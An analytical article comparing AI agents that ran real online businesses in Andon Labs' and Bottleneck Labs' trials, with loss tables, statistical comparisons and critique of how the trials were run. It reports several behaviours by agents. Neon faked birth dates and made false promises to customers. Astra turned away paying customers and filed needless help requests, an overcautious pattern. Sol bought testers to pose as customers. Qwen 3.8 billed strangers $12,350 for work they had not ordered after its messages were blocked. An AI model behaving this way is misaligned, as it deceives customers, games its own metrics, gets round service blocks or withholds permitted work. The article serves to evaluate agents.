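Andon Labs' newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, compares models more directly. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents chose their own ideas, built websites, bought advertising and sold to real customers. Each business had a bank account and a debit card, and could create more agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

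All 15 lost money. The table's losses and sales come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which lists every business, and its revenue figures come from Faisal. Adding revenue to losses gives what each model must have spent.

| | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Total revenue | Average spending per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 / $254 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
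| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 / $503 | 11 | $698 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 / $311 | 1 | $128 | $282 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by spending the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses, just as an idle company might have beaten several agents in CEO-Bench. No business came close to running out of cash, so the trial provides little evidence about how these models behave when money is short.

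The order of the first two models, Astra and Fable, could easily be chance. Shuffling their ten results at random would produce a gap between their averages at least as large as the real one about a quarter of the time. Half of Fable's total loss came from one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, which spent about $840 to make two sales worth $338. Another Fable business, Rescheck Desk, sold energy-code reports to builders and spent about $450 to make four sales worth $316. Astra's lead over Neon is more convincing, since shuffling their results would produce a gap that large only about one time in 60.

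Fable may have been closer to a profit than its losses suggest. Every sale in the trial came through Google's advertising, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically turn about 4%. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced 26 sales and about $1,640 in revenue, compared with total spending of about $1,710. If the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil, the average loss would have fallen from $203 to about $14.

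The 4% rate may be a harsh standard, though. A new website has no reviews or returning customers, so a person running one would probably fall short of 4% too.

Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that Fable and Astra passed to a human. It also made up birth dates on two sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. So Fable and Astra were less independent partly because they were cautious in ways a real business owner would want.

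### Whether Astra was prudent or pessimistic

A 77-hour trial is too short to show whether early spending would have paid off. A business that spends $200 on its website and advertising, then makes a steady profit of $5 a day, would take about six weeks to break even. On the fourth day it would still be almost $200 down, and could look the same as a business that will never make another sale. Fable's Santa Picked Up had made four sales when the trial ended, three weeks before Christmas, and the final accounts don't include any orders that would have followed.

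Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Spending very little was a reasonable plan under the earlier rule for a known end date, since few new businesses can earn back their costs in three days.

But an agent can reach the right conclusion for a poor reason. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. Astra's advertising spending supports this view, because it was too small to produce much data. Fable's figures imply that a click cost at most about $2.60, and Astra spent an average of $65 per business, which would buy 25 clicks at that price. Even if 4% of visitors bought something, a business with 25 visitors would make no sales more than a third of the time. Astra therefore couldn't conclude from a lack of sales that a particular idea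 had failed.

Astra's low spending may have been good judgement, but some of its other choices gave up money without reducing any risk. It mistakenly turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly, in one case even though the Santa actor for the job was available in time. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a trial that was supposed to allow none.

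GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, led Vending-Bench 2 in September, so the model family can find and keep customers when a simulation supplies them. Finding out what strangers will pay for is a different task, and Astra had very little time to do it in the real trial. Running the same 15 businesses for six months would show whether Astra still held back on spending when it had time to earn a return.

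### Agents that slept, and the bill for running them

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, ran two trials in 2026 with less money and fewer rules. In July it gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app with 61 users, $350, a computer and 24 hours, and told it to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the app gained five users and no new revenue.

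The agent began sensibly by checking its cash, revenue and users, but then struggled to advertise because websites blocked it as a bot and it couldn't log in to advertising services. It spent $99.50 on a service that supplies app testers and set up the campaign to give them a reason to pay for the product, in effect buying its own customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting from $4.99 a year and ending with the product free.

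Giving the app away just before the deadline would be a poor way to make a profit, but it fitted the agent's instructions, which were to seek growth and didn't mention profit. Bottleneck Labs nevertheless calls the price cuts panic. Paying testers to become customers is harder to excuse, because it inflated the numbers without growing the business. The agent also failed to notice that its web browser had used up the computer's memory, and it lost three hours, an eighth of its time, to the resulting crash.

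The cash balance fell by $99.50, but Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The remaining $347 or so was presumably the cost of running the model, about three and a half times what the business spent.

The second trial, published in September, gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports about $360 in business spending and about $2,800 in model costs, or about $51 and $400 per agent. On average, running an agent cost more than the $300 it was given.

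Almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one, based on Meta's Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping used up much of the 72 hours they had to earn money, and it saved them nothing because they didn't pay for tokens from their $300. It can be sensible when an agent is waiting for replies to offers. The agents also left most of their money unspent. Their advertisements appeared only 76 times, and their websites had only 11 genuine visitors. Even if 4% of visitors normally buy, there is an almost two-thirds chance that none of 11 would. The businesses failed mainly because hardly anyone saw them, so the trial can't show whether their products were any good.

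Some agents tried to reach customers without paying for it, and together sent 2,797 emails. When a service blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent invoices instead, billing strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs halted the run and cancelled the invoices. If anyone had paid, the money would have counted as revenue, so a higher balance would not have meant a better-run business. *Make Me a Million-Bench* later banned unsolicited messages, which makes its sales better evidence of real demand.

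Including model costs would change the results of the other trials too. Andon Labs didn't publish the model costs of its 15 businesses, and left them out of the businesses' combined loss of $2,742. If each business had used $400 of tokens, like the average agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial, the bill would have been $6,000, more than twice the published loss. These costs matter less for a larger business. An agent that costs $130 a day is too expensive for a café that takes in $70 a day, but could be cheap for a company with a million dollars in monthly sales.

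### What a fair comparison would need

No person ran a comparable café, shop or online business in any of these trials. Many new cafés lose money in their first months, and many people given $1,000 and 77 hours would also end up with less than they started with. Andon Labs could have learned a good deal by giving five people $1,000 each, which would have cost at most $5,000 plus their pay. The agents lost money, but without such a comparison we can't tell whether people would have done better.

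The customers in these trials were also unusual. Publicity attracts curious people who buy once, which makes early results look better, but it also attracts people who demand 99% discounts to see what will happen. Anthropic's staff did both. An ordinary shop would have fewer customers of either kind, so its results could be better or worse.

The companies that run these trials benefit from the attention. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs' main business is testing models for leading AI developers before release, and that it also has vending machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Andon Labs' profile at the investor Y Combinator describes its aim as building organisations without humans in the loop. *Make Me a Million-Bench* ran on its own platform for autonomous companies, and in September announced that it was opening a platform to others. Barmann (2026),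 in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing. Bottleneck Labs, also a company, promotes its trials with headlines about fake invoices and spam.

Success would help Andon Labs sell its platform, but spectacular failures attract readers and make testing look necessary. Figures that count against a company's own interest, such as Andon Labs' list of 15 losses, are the easiest to believe. Petersson's remark that humans could hardly do better at running a vending machine deserves more caution, as do anecdotes that either company picked from thousands of ordinary decisions.

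Andon Labs partly addresses the problem of small sample sizes by copying a real business, with the agent's full history, and continuing the copy as a simulation. For the first few turns, the agent has almost no way to tell that anything has changed. The company first used this method to replay a request that a radio agent had received for a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never.

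The same method would work for decisions about money. Andon Labs could copy the café as it was in May, with less than $5,000 left and a cupboard full of gloves, and have several models place the next order 25 times each. That would show how often each model checks the balance, takes earlier purchases into account and cuts spending. Because customers in the copy would be simulated, the test could not measure how real customers respond over the following months.
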